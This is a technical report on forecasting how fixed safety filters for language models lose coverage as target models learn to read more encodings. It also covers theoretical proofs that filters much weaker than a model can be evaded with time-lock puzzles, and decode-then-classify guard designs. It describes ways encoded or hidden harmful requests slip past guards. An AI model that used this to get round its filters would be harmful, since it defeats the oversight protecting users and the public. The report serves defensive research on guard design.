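The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026) published this figure for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend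 lines, and METR's range is now four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

No reasonable forecast range based on extending the 2022–2025 line would have included such a fall. If progress in fluency in the invented encoding had sped up by the same factor, models would have gone from 40% to 80% in under two months instead of a year.

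There is no sign that fluency did so. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break in the loss occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the new pace is catching up and won't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the earlier part of the curve, and notes that the test sample was small.

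The loss also leaves out much of what enables a model to read a cipher. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A defender who used loss as the capability axis would have expected the two to read ciphers equally well. Loss might suit low-resource languages better, because models learn vocabulary mainly from text in pretraining, but a loss measured on program code is weak evidence of how well a model reads Yoruba.

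### Putting a range on the date

A one-year forecast for the invented encoding needs a range. With 100 texts per test, the defender could report a central estimate of one year and a range of seven months to two years, assuming the trend continues. The defender should give a separate figure for a break in the trend. If the pace doubled, as it did in 2024, the early end of the range would move to between three and four months. A greater speedup, such as one caused by a new tool, is better treated as an event to watch for than as a tail of the distribution.

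To check such ranges, the forecaster can hide the newest model's score, predict it from older models' scores, and repeat this for earlier models. If 95% ranges contain the true score only two-thirds of the time, they are too narrow. Ruan and colleagues suggest that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to fit curves of this kind. Most of these can be open models, which anyone can download and test cheaply.

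A defender should plan for the early end of the range, because preparing a decoder or testing a guard in a new language six months too soon takes some extra staff time, while doing it six months late means the target model can read text that the guard can't.

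## Estimating how fast a fixed filter loses coverage

A crossing date applies to a single encoding, but a guard faces every encoding that the target model can read. To forecast how well a guard will hold up, a defender has to combine the encodings into one figure, coverage:

*C* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of encoding *i*, *r*ᵢ is 1 if the target model can read the encoding and 0 if not, and *g*ᵢ is 1 if the guard handles it and 0 if not. The guard handles an encoding if it blocks harmful prompts in that encoding and lets harmless ones through.

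Treating *g*ᵢ as all or nothing is a simplification, but guards often do behave that way. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested guards on harmful requests hidden in images, and the guards blocked none of them in five of the six tests. A guard that could read the images even badly would probably have caught a few. Guards can also differ widely on the same encoding. When Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests in full-width letters, the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. *g*ᵢ can be a fraction for encodings that a guard gets right only some of the time.

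### The decay of an unchanged list

Suppose the target model reads 20 encodings of equal weight and the guard handles 18 of them, so coverage is 90%. Suppose also that the number of readable encodings doubles every year as the operator installs better models. If nobody changes the guard's list, coverage falls to 45% (18/40) after one year and 22.5% (18/80) after two.

Adding entries at a steady pace slows the loss of coverage but doesn't stop it. With ten additions a year, coverage is 28/40, or 70%, after one year and 38/80, or 47.5%, after two. To stay at 90%, the team would have to add 18 entries in the first year and 36 in the second.

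A team whose output grows with the problem does better, but it still needs time to notice each new encoding and prepare for it. Say that it eventually handles a share *q* of the newly readable encodings, each after a lag *L*. At any moment, it then handles *q* of the encodings that were readable *L* ago. If the readable set doubles in time *T*, the set was smaller then by a factor of 2^(−*L*/*T*), so coverage levels off at

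*C* = *q* × 2^(−*L*/*T*)

For a team that handles 90% of new encodings after six months, this gives 0.9 × 2^(−0.5), or about 64%.

| Year | Readable encodings | Unchanged list | Ten additions a year | 90% of new encodings, six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 40 | 45% | 70% | 64% |
| 2 | 80 | 22.5% | 47.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 160 | 11% | 30% | 64% |

Cutting the lag to two months would raise the level to 80%, and cutting it to a week would raise it to 89%. A shorter lag can't raise it above *q*, so a team that never handles a fifth of new encodings can't keep coverage above 80%.

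The formula assumes smooth growth, but the readable set jumps when the operator installs a new model. If one upgrade a year doubles the set and the team catches up six months later, coverage is 45% for half of each year and 90% for the other half. The average is close to the 64% in the table, but the low point is much worse. The operator can avoid this drop by testing the new model and extending the guard before the upgrade, which eliminates the lag for every encoding tested.

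### Estimating the doubling time

The yearly doubling is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate. To measure it, a forecaster would run the same fluency test on successive target models over one set of encodings, count how many encodings each model scores above the threshold on, and plot the counts against capability or release date.

The panel has to include many encodings that today's models can't read. CipherBank has only nine ciphers, so it could never show growth beyond nine. Small counts also make the estimate imprecise. If last year's model read 5 encodings on a panel and this year's reads 10, the doubling time appears to be one year, but a count of 8 this year would have implied almost 18 months, and a count of 12 would have implied less than 10 months.

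Estimating coverage also requires testing the guard on the same encodings. Zhang and colleagues tested two guards on 19 encodings but deliberately make no claim about target models. Verma and colleagues tested guards on 73 languages and ciphers. Running several generations of target models on either set would supply the missing target-model results.

Whether the growth is exponential depends on how many encodings there are at each level of difficulty. Frontier capability grows by about 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so yearly doubling means that each 0.55 units adds as many encodings as were already within reach. Stacked encodings could produce such growth because their number multiplies with each layer. Starting from 20 natural languages, yearly doubling would use up the world's 7,000 or so in eight and a half years.

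Other kinds of filter provide some evidence of how fast a fixed defence decays. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If coverage is the share of attacks caught, it fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. If it kept falling by the same proportion every nine months, it would halve in about nine and a half years.

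That decay is far slower than in the invented example, but it came from changes in what people sent and would have happened even if models had learned no new encodings. The attacks were mostly variations on wording that people shared on public websites, and the team simulated part of the data from users' votes.

*DRIFT* (2026) studies detectors for domain names that malware generates automatically. The researchers trained the detectors on data from one year and tested them on every later year up to 2025. Misses rose sharply as the gap widened, and yearly retraining helped only briefly. A defender could test guards the same way, by freezing the list as it stood in 2024 and measuring its coverage against the target models of 2025 and 2026.

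### When the readable set has no end

The example so far assumes that someone can count the readable encodings, which becomes impossible once the target model can follow a rule stated in the prompt. For instance, a user could make up a table that pairs each letter with a different two-digit number. There are about 3 × 10^50 such tables, and a model that can apply one can apply any of them because the procedure is the same. Once the model also has a code interpreter to apply them reliably, the number of readable encodings goes from 20 to practically infinite, and a doubling time can no longer describe the growth.

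A forecaster can get back to a finite number by counting families of encodings, such as all letter shifts or all letter-to-number tables, but coverage then depends on how the forecaster defines the families. Suppose that one of the 20 encodings in the example is "letter shifts". If the forecaster counts the 25 shifts separately, there are 44 readable encodings. With the same guard and model, coverage then rises to 42/44, or 95%, if the guard handles letter shifts, and falls to 18/44, or 41%, if they are one of the two families it misses. A forecaster should therefore fix the families before testing and use the same ones for every model.

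A guard also counts as covering a family only if it handles the family as a whole. An enumerative guard that stores a hundred letter-to-number tables covers almost none of that family.

Weights solve the counting problem more directly because they can add up to 100% even when the number of encodings is unlimited. If 5% of the total weight belongs to encodings that users make up and explain in the prompt, a fixed list can cover at most 95%, however long it is.

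### Ordinary traffic or the worst gap

An operator who wants to know how often the guard will misjudge a typical encoded prompt can weight each encoding by its frequency in ordinary traffic. Those weights are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an adversary looks for an encoding that the guard doesn't handle and uses only that one.

If the two encodings that the guard misses in the example make up one in a thousand encoded prompts, coverage is 99.9% by traffic and 90% with equal weights. Against someone who knows of the gap, the relevant measure is worst-case coverage, the lowest *g*ᵢ of any readable encoding, which is zero here. It stays at zero until the guard handles every readable encoding, so it is a poor measure of progress, but it is the right measure when a single harmful answer could do serious damage. An operator should report it next to the traffic figure and list the encodings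 that cause the gap.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves a similar result for a standard measure of whether a detector's confidence is justified. If a detector confidently passes *m* attacks among *N* prompts, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to its average error. A hundred misses among a million prompts add at most 0.0001, so the average error can look almost perfect even if the detector missed every attack.

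Traffic weights are also hard to measure for newly readable encodings, where they matter most. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations, removes the original responses and has a new model answer instead, which shows how often unwanted behaviour would occur in ordinary use. An operator could count the encodings in a similar sample. But people seldom send a model text that it can't read, so last year's traffic will contain very little in the encodings that this year's model has just learned to read, and weights based on that traffic will make the newest gaps look unimportant.

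Rare encodings may not show up in the sample at all. If an encoding doesn't appear in a million randomly chosen prompts, its true share could still be as high as three in a million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A service that receives a billion prompts a day could then receive 3,000 prompts in that encoding every day.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that replaying traffic loses precision for very rare events. Their method generates prompts from an artificial distribution and searches step by step for the rare ones that trigger a behaviour, while tracking their probability. The behaviours they studied were excessively long or repetitive answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about encodings. But the estimates varied a lot with the model used to generate the prompts, and the researchers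 warn against reading them as rates in real use. Coverage figures need the same warning because they hold only for the weights used to calculate them.

### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

A guard will occasionally miss a prompt even in an encoding it handles, and a test of a thousand prompts may not reveal any misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict such failures in language models from small tests. The method first estimates how often each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour if the model answered it many times. This "elicitation probability" can be well above zero even for a query that has not yet caused a failure.

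Three measures of risk follow from elicitation probability. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Aggregate risk can be high even when every query is fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

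To predict the worst queries in a deployment much larger than the test, Jones and colleagues use a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.01. The negative base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Shrinking it by a third again gives 4/3, or a probability of about 5% for the riskiest query in 10,000. Another step gives 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, since two points would be too few.

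The forecasts were fairly accurate for 2024 models. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse tests. But they assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study adversaries who adapt.

That assumption fails when the guard doesn't handle an encoding. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is in such an encoding. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten million will include about a hundred. Results on the other test prompts don't indicate what will happen to those hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the forecast tends to be too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that the deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast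 on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the chance that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A defender can largely avoid the problem by testing each readable encoding separately, forecasting the rare misses within it, and applying the weights only at the end. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the target model's own failures without extrapolating. It samples answers from a version of the model deliberately made less safe, then corrects for the difference, so finding rare harmful answers takes far fewer samples. Both approaches work only for encodings that someone has thought to test.

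### How quickly a team can respond

The update lag depends on how quickly a team notices a gap and how quickly it can close it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argued that developers should put effort into both, because no fixed defence had held up for long. Their benchmark has six kinds of attack, and a defence sees one or a few examples of each before it has to stop others. The team retrained the guard on about 1,000 variations of each kind, written by a language model. With one example of each kind, attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. Regular expressions worked well on the original kinds but much less well on new variants.

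One of the six kinds of attack used encodings. The examples were in letter shifts and numeric character codes, and the unseen variant was in Morse code. The guard could have learned to block anything that looks enciphered, because the harmless prompts in training came from ordinary chatbot conversations, which contain little enciphered text. That would be a simpler explanation for the result than the guard learning from one encoding to handle another. The team measured false alarms on the same kind of conversations, so the test would not have revealed whether the guard also blocked harmless enciphered text.

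According to Peng and colleagues, a fast response is enough if developers spot new attacks early and update the guard promptly, and if no single failure can do great harm. A guard team can't control the last condition, and if one answered prompt could cause a catastrophe, updating the guard the next day is too late.

The security company Sangfor has since put a system of this kind into production, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new disguise, a language model infers the rewriting rules behind it and applies combinations of them to plain harmful and harmless requests that are already correctly labelled. The system then checks the roughly 4,000 resulting examples, retrains the guard and tests it. The new version goes live only if its F1 score is at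 least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. The old process could handle only three or four threats a month, so the 15 that arrived in the new system's first two months would have left a backlog of at least seven. The new system closed all but one, an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. Defenders should therefore expect a lower *q* for rare languages than for ciphers, where a short program can produce as many correct examples as they need.

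With *q* at 14/15, a lag of one day and a yearly doubling, the formula gives 93% coverage. But Sangfor measures the lag from when staff confirm a threat. If an encoding had gone unnoticed for three months before staff confirmed it, coverage would level off at 78%. Once repair takes a day, nearly all the remaining lag is the time it takes to notice the encoding.

Automatic detection helps only partly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them, adapting to a new attack in a median of two update steps. When Ming and colleagues tried it on six of Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to two of them because the prompts looked ordinary. Enciphered text should be easier to notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) raises an alarm when the overall distribution of a guard's scores shifts. Such a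 monitor would probably miss a handful of encoded prompts among millions, especially if the guard gives text it can't read the same low scores as harmless text.

Faster updates can also introduce errors. Pal and colleagues investigate signs of a new problem but never let them change the live policy automatically. They propose changes based on one set of examples and accept them only if they work on a second set, keeping near-duplicates in the same set. Retraining a whole guard can make it worse at things it used to do well. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) avoids this by training a small separate model for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. Only the router, which decides which small model sees a prompt, needs an update. For encodings, the router would have to recognise the encoding, and that step fails when the encoding is new.

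Experiments by Piet and colleagues suggest that frequent updates matter less when people do the labelling. A detector that began with one week of data and retrained on human labels caught 99.8% of attacks with weekly updates and 99.6% with updates every two months, at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. When it retrained on its own predictions, it caught 97.3% with weekly updates and 95.5% with updates every two months, and the two-month result was no better than never retraining. A guard that can't read an encoding would label harmful prompts in it as safe, so retraining on its own labels would reinforce the mistake.

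### Measuring graceful degradation

A defence degrades gracefully if its coverage falls little, or even rises, when the target model improves and nobody updates the defence. The natural measure is the change in coverage per unit of target capability:

*G* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the coverage of the same defence with an older and a newer target model, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are those models' capabilities. The encodings, families and weights have to stay the same too, or *G* will partly reflect changes in the test. A defender can measure *G* without waiting for a new model by comparing a current model with older ones.

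In the invented example, the unchanged list loses 45 points of coverage in the first year. If capability rises by 0.55 units each year, *G* is −82 points per unit in the first year but only −41 in the second. The list loses the same proportion of its coverage in both years, but it has less left to lose in the second. Counting halvings instead gives the same rate in both years, 1.8 per unit of capability.

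Suppose a different defence handles 14 of the 20 encodings and, without any update, 32 of the 40 that the next model reads. Its coverage rises from 70% to 80%, so *G* is +18 points per unit. It covers less than the list at first but much more a year later. A defence that always covers 10% has a *G* of zero, so *G* is useful only alongside the level of coverage.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies plotted safety against capability and showed that more capable models tended to resist misuse better, but he credited the improvement mainly to developers' effort and investment. A trend across released models mixes the effects of capability with those of effort and investment, which is why *G* requires the defence to stay unchanged.

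Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that judges prompts by whether they make a model give harmful answers, regardless of wording. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months in which their fixed detector got worse. For two kinds of attack absent from the original data, it caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks, while the regularly retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. But the monitor tested prompts on the same model throughout, so the result shows only that its accuracy is stable as attacks change. Measuring *G* for such a monitor would mean keeping it unchanged and repeating the test with newer target models.

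## What theory says about filters weaker than the model

Measuring *G* shows how one defence performs as target models improve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model it protects can be reliable for every model. The proof relies on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

### Time-lock puzzles

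A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little work to create and a great deal of work to open, even for someone with many computers. The puzzle sets the amount of computation needed to open it, so a faster computer opens it sooner. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) loosely compares it to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed.

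Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number *n* and chooses a starting number. To open the puzzle, the recipient squares the starting number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The final remainder is the key to the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers hardly speeds up the work.

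If the primes are 7 and 11, then *n* = 77. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times, the recipient gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender can skip most of this work. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Anyone who knows the two primes knows that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With primes of realistic size, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications even if the recipient needs a trillion.

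Real puzzles use values of *n* that are hundreds of digits long, because small numbers like 77 are easy to factor. Nobody has proved that people who don't know the primes can't find a shortcut for the squaring, but decades of work on similar cryptography have not produced one. A large quantum computer would make a shortcut possible. Researchers have since designed puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof also works with those puzzles.

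### The theorem on input filters

The main theorem has four premises:

1. The filter is much faster than the model.
2. The filter has no access to the model's internals. Its designers can send the model as many test prompts as they like while training the filter, but the filter can't use the model's weights when it judges a prompt.
3. Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Without this premise, a filter could block everything, or allow only a short list of approved prompts.
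4. Secure time-lock puzzles exist.

Under these premises, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating prompts that make it give harmful answers but that the filter can hardly distinguish from innocent ones. The filter's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the numbers in the puzzle get longer.

The proof treats innocent prompts as text from a language model, which picks each word partly at random. A suitably prepared puzzle looks like random digits to anyone without the time to open it, so it can replace the random choices, and the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. A fast filter that could pick out such prompts could also distinguish the puzzle from random digits, which would contradict the fourth premise. Ball and colleagues construct a model for the theorem that has enough time to recover the digits, open the puzzle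 and answer the request inside. It almost always behaves like the normal model it was made from when given an ordinary innocent prompt.

The theorem covers filters that are "much faster" than the model, meaning that if the model takes about *t* steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps. Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 whose value the theorem doesn't give. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million. It doesn't cover a filter that always takes a tenth as many steps as the model, however large both become.

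By size alone, real guards are closer to that last case. The guards in the comparison by Verma and colleagues were roughly 5 to 70 times smaller than the main model in the same experiments. But size understates the difference, because solving a puzzle depends on how many steps a system can take in sequence. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers runs 10,000 times in sequence, while a guard may run only once. An agent that works on a task for six hours has about 216,000 times as long as a guard with a limit of 100 milliseconds.

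Ball and colleagues also prove two versions that cover much slower filters, including ones slower than the model. In one, the model and the sender share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key that anyone, including the filter, can look up. Both assume a model built to cooperate with malicious users.

### Output filters and filters that rewrite prompts

An output filter has more information than an input filter, since it receives both the prompt and the answer. But *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, ICLR version) proves a similar result for output filters. For any model whose answers are varied enough, the paper constructs a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if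 the filter runs for longer than the model, so a bigger filter would not be enough.

The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to judge. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The measure of harm in the proof represents what eventually happens in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computation than either the model or the filter can perform. The theorem is no reason to expect an output filter to miss a plain-text answer to an obviously dangerous request.

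Some filters rewrite a prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message even if the filter doesn't detect it. The theorem on these filters uses watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's text so that the developer can later identify the text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, such as swapping words for synonyms, then a hidden request can survive a filter that makes only those edits. No existing watermark survives every edit that keeps the meaning, so the theorem doesn't cover filters that rewrite prompts more thoroughly.

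### A constructed model

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Greg Gluch, warns against reading too much into the main theorem. The theorem starts from an ordinary model and constructs a new one that the filter can't protect, but it doesn't show that any model already in use has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's headline that AI protections "will always have holes" is therefore too strong for deployed systems. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that a fast filter will work regardless of which model it protects.

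The 2025 paper acknowledges that its model behaves in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner". The model checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which no developer would knowingly train it to do. The user needs no secret arrangement with the model, but someone must have given the model this behaviour. A real model with a code interpreter could do the squaring needed to solve the puzzle if the user's prompt contained the instruction, but the filter would receive that instruction too.

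Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing the 2016 attack on contracts that run automatically on the Ethereum network. Thieves took more than $60 million through a type of flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. The attack is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely such a model is, because people remember the theoretical weaknesses that led to disasters and forget the rest.

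The theorem also doesn't predict how often ordinary encodings get past guards. Undoing a letter shift or base64 takes very little computing power, so when a guard misses a prompt encoded this way, it is usually because nobody gave it a decoder. More time also wouldn't help a guard read Yoruba if it had never learned the vocabulary. In small experiments for the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues found that two real guards missed many harmful requests that the models behind them could process.

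### Can intelligence and judgment be separated?

The title of the 2025 paper refers to its broader conclusion that developers can't separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment. A filter much weaker than the model can miss harmful requests. An operator with an equally capable filter might as well use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

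Ball and colleagues direct this argument at the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the actions of AI agents. Bengio's team accepts that such a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that there would then be little reason to use the untrusted system. They add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is.

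The proofs don't fully support this conclusion. An operator can have good reasons to run two equally capable models, because one that only judges requests never has to act on them. The theorem on input filters also assumes that the filter can't use the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to classifiers that read them. Such a classifier can use the model's intelligence while a separate component makes the judgment.

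The conference version drops the phrase from its title and abstract, and concludes instead that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem rules out filters far weaker than the model, but it doesn't establish how strong a filter must be to work, so it doesn't quite support that conclusion either. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't rule out an equally powerful filter, but that suitable prompts might fool that filter too.

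### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already identified a different limit, which doesn't depend on speed. It applies to rules about what a text means, such as "no instructions for tax fraud". If an answer breaks such a rule, so does any encoded version the recipient can decode. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a user describes, and conclude that an output filter which doesn't know what the user can decode has to permit either everything or nothing.

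To prove this, suppose a filter permits "The museum opens at ten" and forbids some other text. A rule that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original. For a user who knows the rule, the museum sentence means the forbidden text, so the filter should have blocked it. The same reasoning applies to every sentence the filter permits.

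Glukhov and colleagues expected code interpreters to let models apply such rules reliably, and interpreters now do this for most rules a user can state. The swapping rule is still unrealistic, because a user would already need the forbidden text to write the rule. A practical rule has to work on text the user has never seen, as a cipher does.

The result also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. A filter that reads the prompt as well may find the rule there, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to input filters. For prompts that contain programs, they rely instead on Rice's theorem. It implies that no algorithm can always determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the same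 theorem to agents that write and run code. Any dangerous program has infinitely many equivalents, since a programmer can keep adding instructions that never run, so no finite blacklist can contain them all. Similarly, the enumerative guard can't list every encoding.

Rice's theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. Franco and Gershenson show that with limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can in principle determine whether an agent is safe, but that the general problem probably takes far too long to solve. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) likewise points out that a perfect guard can exist if the model's answers have a maximum length. Given a fixed list of forbidden texts, the guard could look up each answer in a table. But a table of every 100-character string of letters and spaces would need about 10^143 entries, so nobody could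 build it.

Amer and colleagues also prove that if no algorithm can apply a policy correctly to every text, then any guard will misjudge infinitely many texts. But all of those texts might be longer than anything a user will ever receive, in which case the guard would never make a mistake in practice. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for a guard's average error. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem, in which the defender expects some failures and limits the damage they can do.

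### Consequences for a forecast

The most useful idea in these proofs for forecasting is the gap between what the model and the guard can each do with a prompt. This gap has two parts, which an operator should track separately. The compute gap is the ratio of the model's computation on a prompt to the guard's, and the reading gap is what coverage measures.

The compute gap can grow even if the model stays the same. Suppose a guard takes 0.1 seconds per prompt and the model takes 2, so the ratio is 20. If the operator lets the model reason for 20 seconds, the ratio becomes 200. The model may then be able to read more ciphers, so the operator should repeat the fluency and coverage tests.

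A guard can narrow the gap by spending more time on difficult prompts. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that this can help in principle. They construct a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. The task is artificial and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, but the idea is practical. A guard that spends 0.1 seconds on 99% of prompts and 10 seconds on the rest averages about 0.2 seconds per prompt. It needs a quick way to pick out the difficult 1%, which is feasible for most ciphers because they look odd, but not for the prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem, which look ordinary.

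None of these results shows when a model will outgrow its filter. The theorem on input filters has an unknown exponent and is proved for a constructed model, so it can't be used to convert a 200-fold compute gap into a miss rate or the month when coverage will fall below the operator's minimum. Those estimates still have to come from fluency curves and tests of the guard.

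## Decoding or translating the input before classifying it

Ordinary guards judge plain English fairly well, so having a capable language model restore each prompt to plain English before the guard reads it can help narrow the gap between the guard and its target model. A fixed pattern decoder, like the one in *Reflex-Guard*, undoes only the encodings it was programmed to handle. A language model needs no such list, because it can also apply a rule it finds in the prompt or recognise a cipher that nobody prepared it for. The design's coverage depends on what the decoding model can read.

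### One harmless request, step by step

*Blind, Not Weak* built and tested a filter of this kind for models that accept text and images. Suppose a user uploads a picture of the museum sentence in base64 and types "Translate this into French."

1. **Recovery.** A model that can read images transcribes the picture exactly, as `VGhlIG11c2V1bSBvcGVucyBhdCB0ZW4u`. The system joins this to the typed request.
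2. **Decoding.** The model says in one or two plain sentences what the user wants, namely a French translation of "The museum opens at ten." Its instructions forbid it to answer or comply.
3. **Classification.** An ordinary guard reads the restatement and returns "safe".
4. **Second check.** The same guard reads the text as it stood before decoding. It can't make sense of the base64, finds nothing else to object to, and returns "safe" again.

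If either verdict had been "unsafe", the user would have received a fixed refusal. Both were "safe", so the target model answers the original picture and request. A clumsy restatement therefore can't make the answer worse, but any harmful content the decoder left out still reaches the target model.

Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. In many typefaces, a lowercase l looks like a capital I. A transcriber that confuses them turns `VGhl` into `VGhI`, and even a perfect decoder then returns "ThH" instead of "The".

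### Making text visible and decoding it

The team tested five guards with two small target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, each of which did its own recovery and decoding. The test set was 100 harmful requests in five text encodings and six kinds of image. To find out which step helped, the team changed what the guard read and counted how often it blocked. The table gives the percentage of requests WildGuard blocked with Qwen2.5-VL as the target model, averaged over the six kinds of image.

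| What the guard read | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The typed text only | 9 | 0 |
| An exact transcription of the image | 92 | 69 |
| The transcription, reworded but not decoded | 42 | 46 |
| The transcription, decoded | 69 | 48 |

Transcription helped most, raising the block rate by 69 to 84 points for the four guards that can't read images, but by only 17 for the one that can. Rewording the text lowered the rate by 42 to 51 points from the plain transcription. Decoding the text gave a rate 25 to 27 points higher than rewording it, which was still below the rate for the plain transcription for every guard. The transcription kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, and the decoded version about 40%.

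These images contained ordinary English, so there was no cipher to undo. The 26 points measure how much better a guard does when the input is reworded to bring out the underlying request, not how much decoding helps with text the guard can't read at all. They do show that decoding everything is a mistake, because a summary of readable text leaves out evidence the guard could have used.

Transcription raised WildGuard's block rate on harmless requests by 69 percentage points and Llama Guard 3's by only 9, although it raised their block rates on harmful requests by similar amounts (84 and 70 points, respectively). The harmless requests came from a benchmark of prompts that look harmful, so the 69-point increase is much larger than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, and the difference between the guards is more informative.

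### When decoding erases the signal

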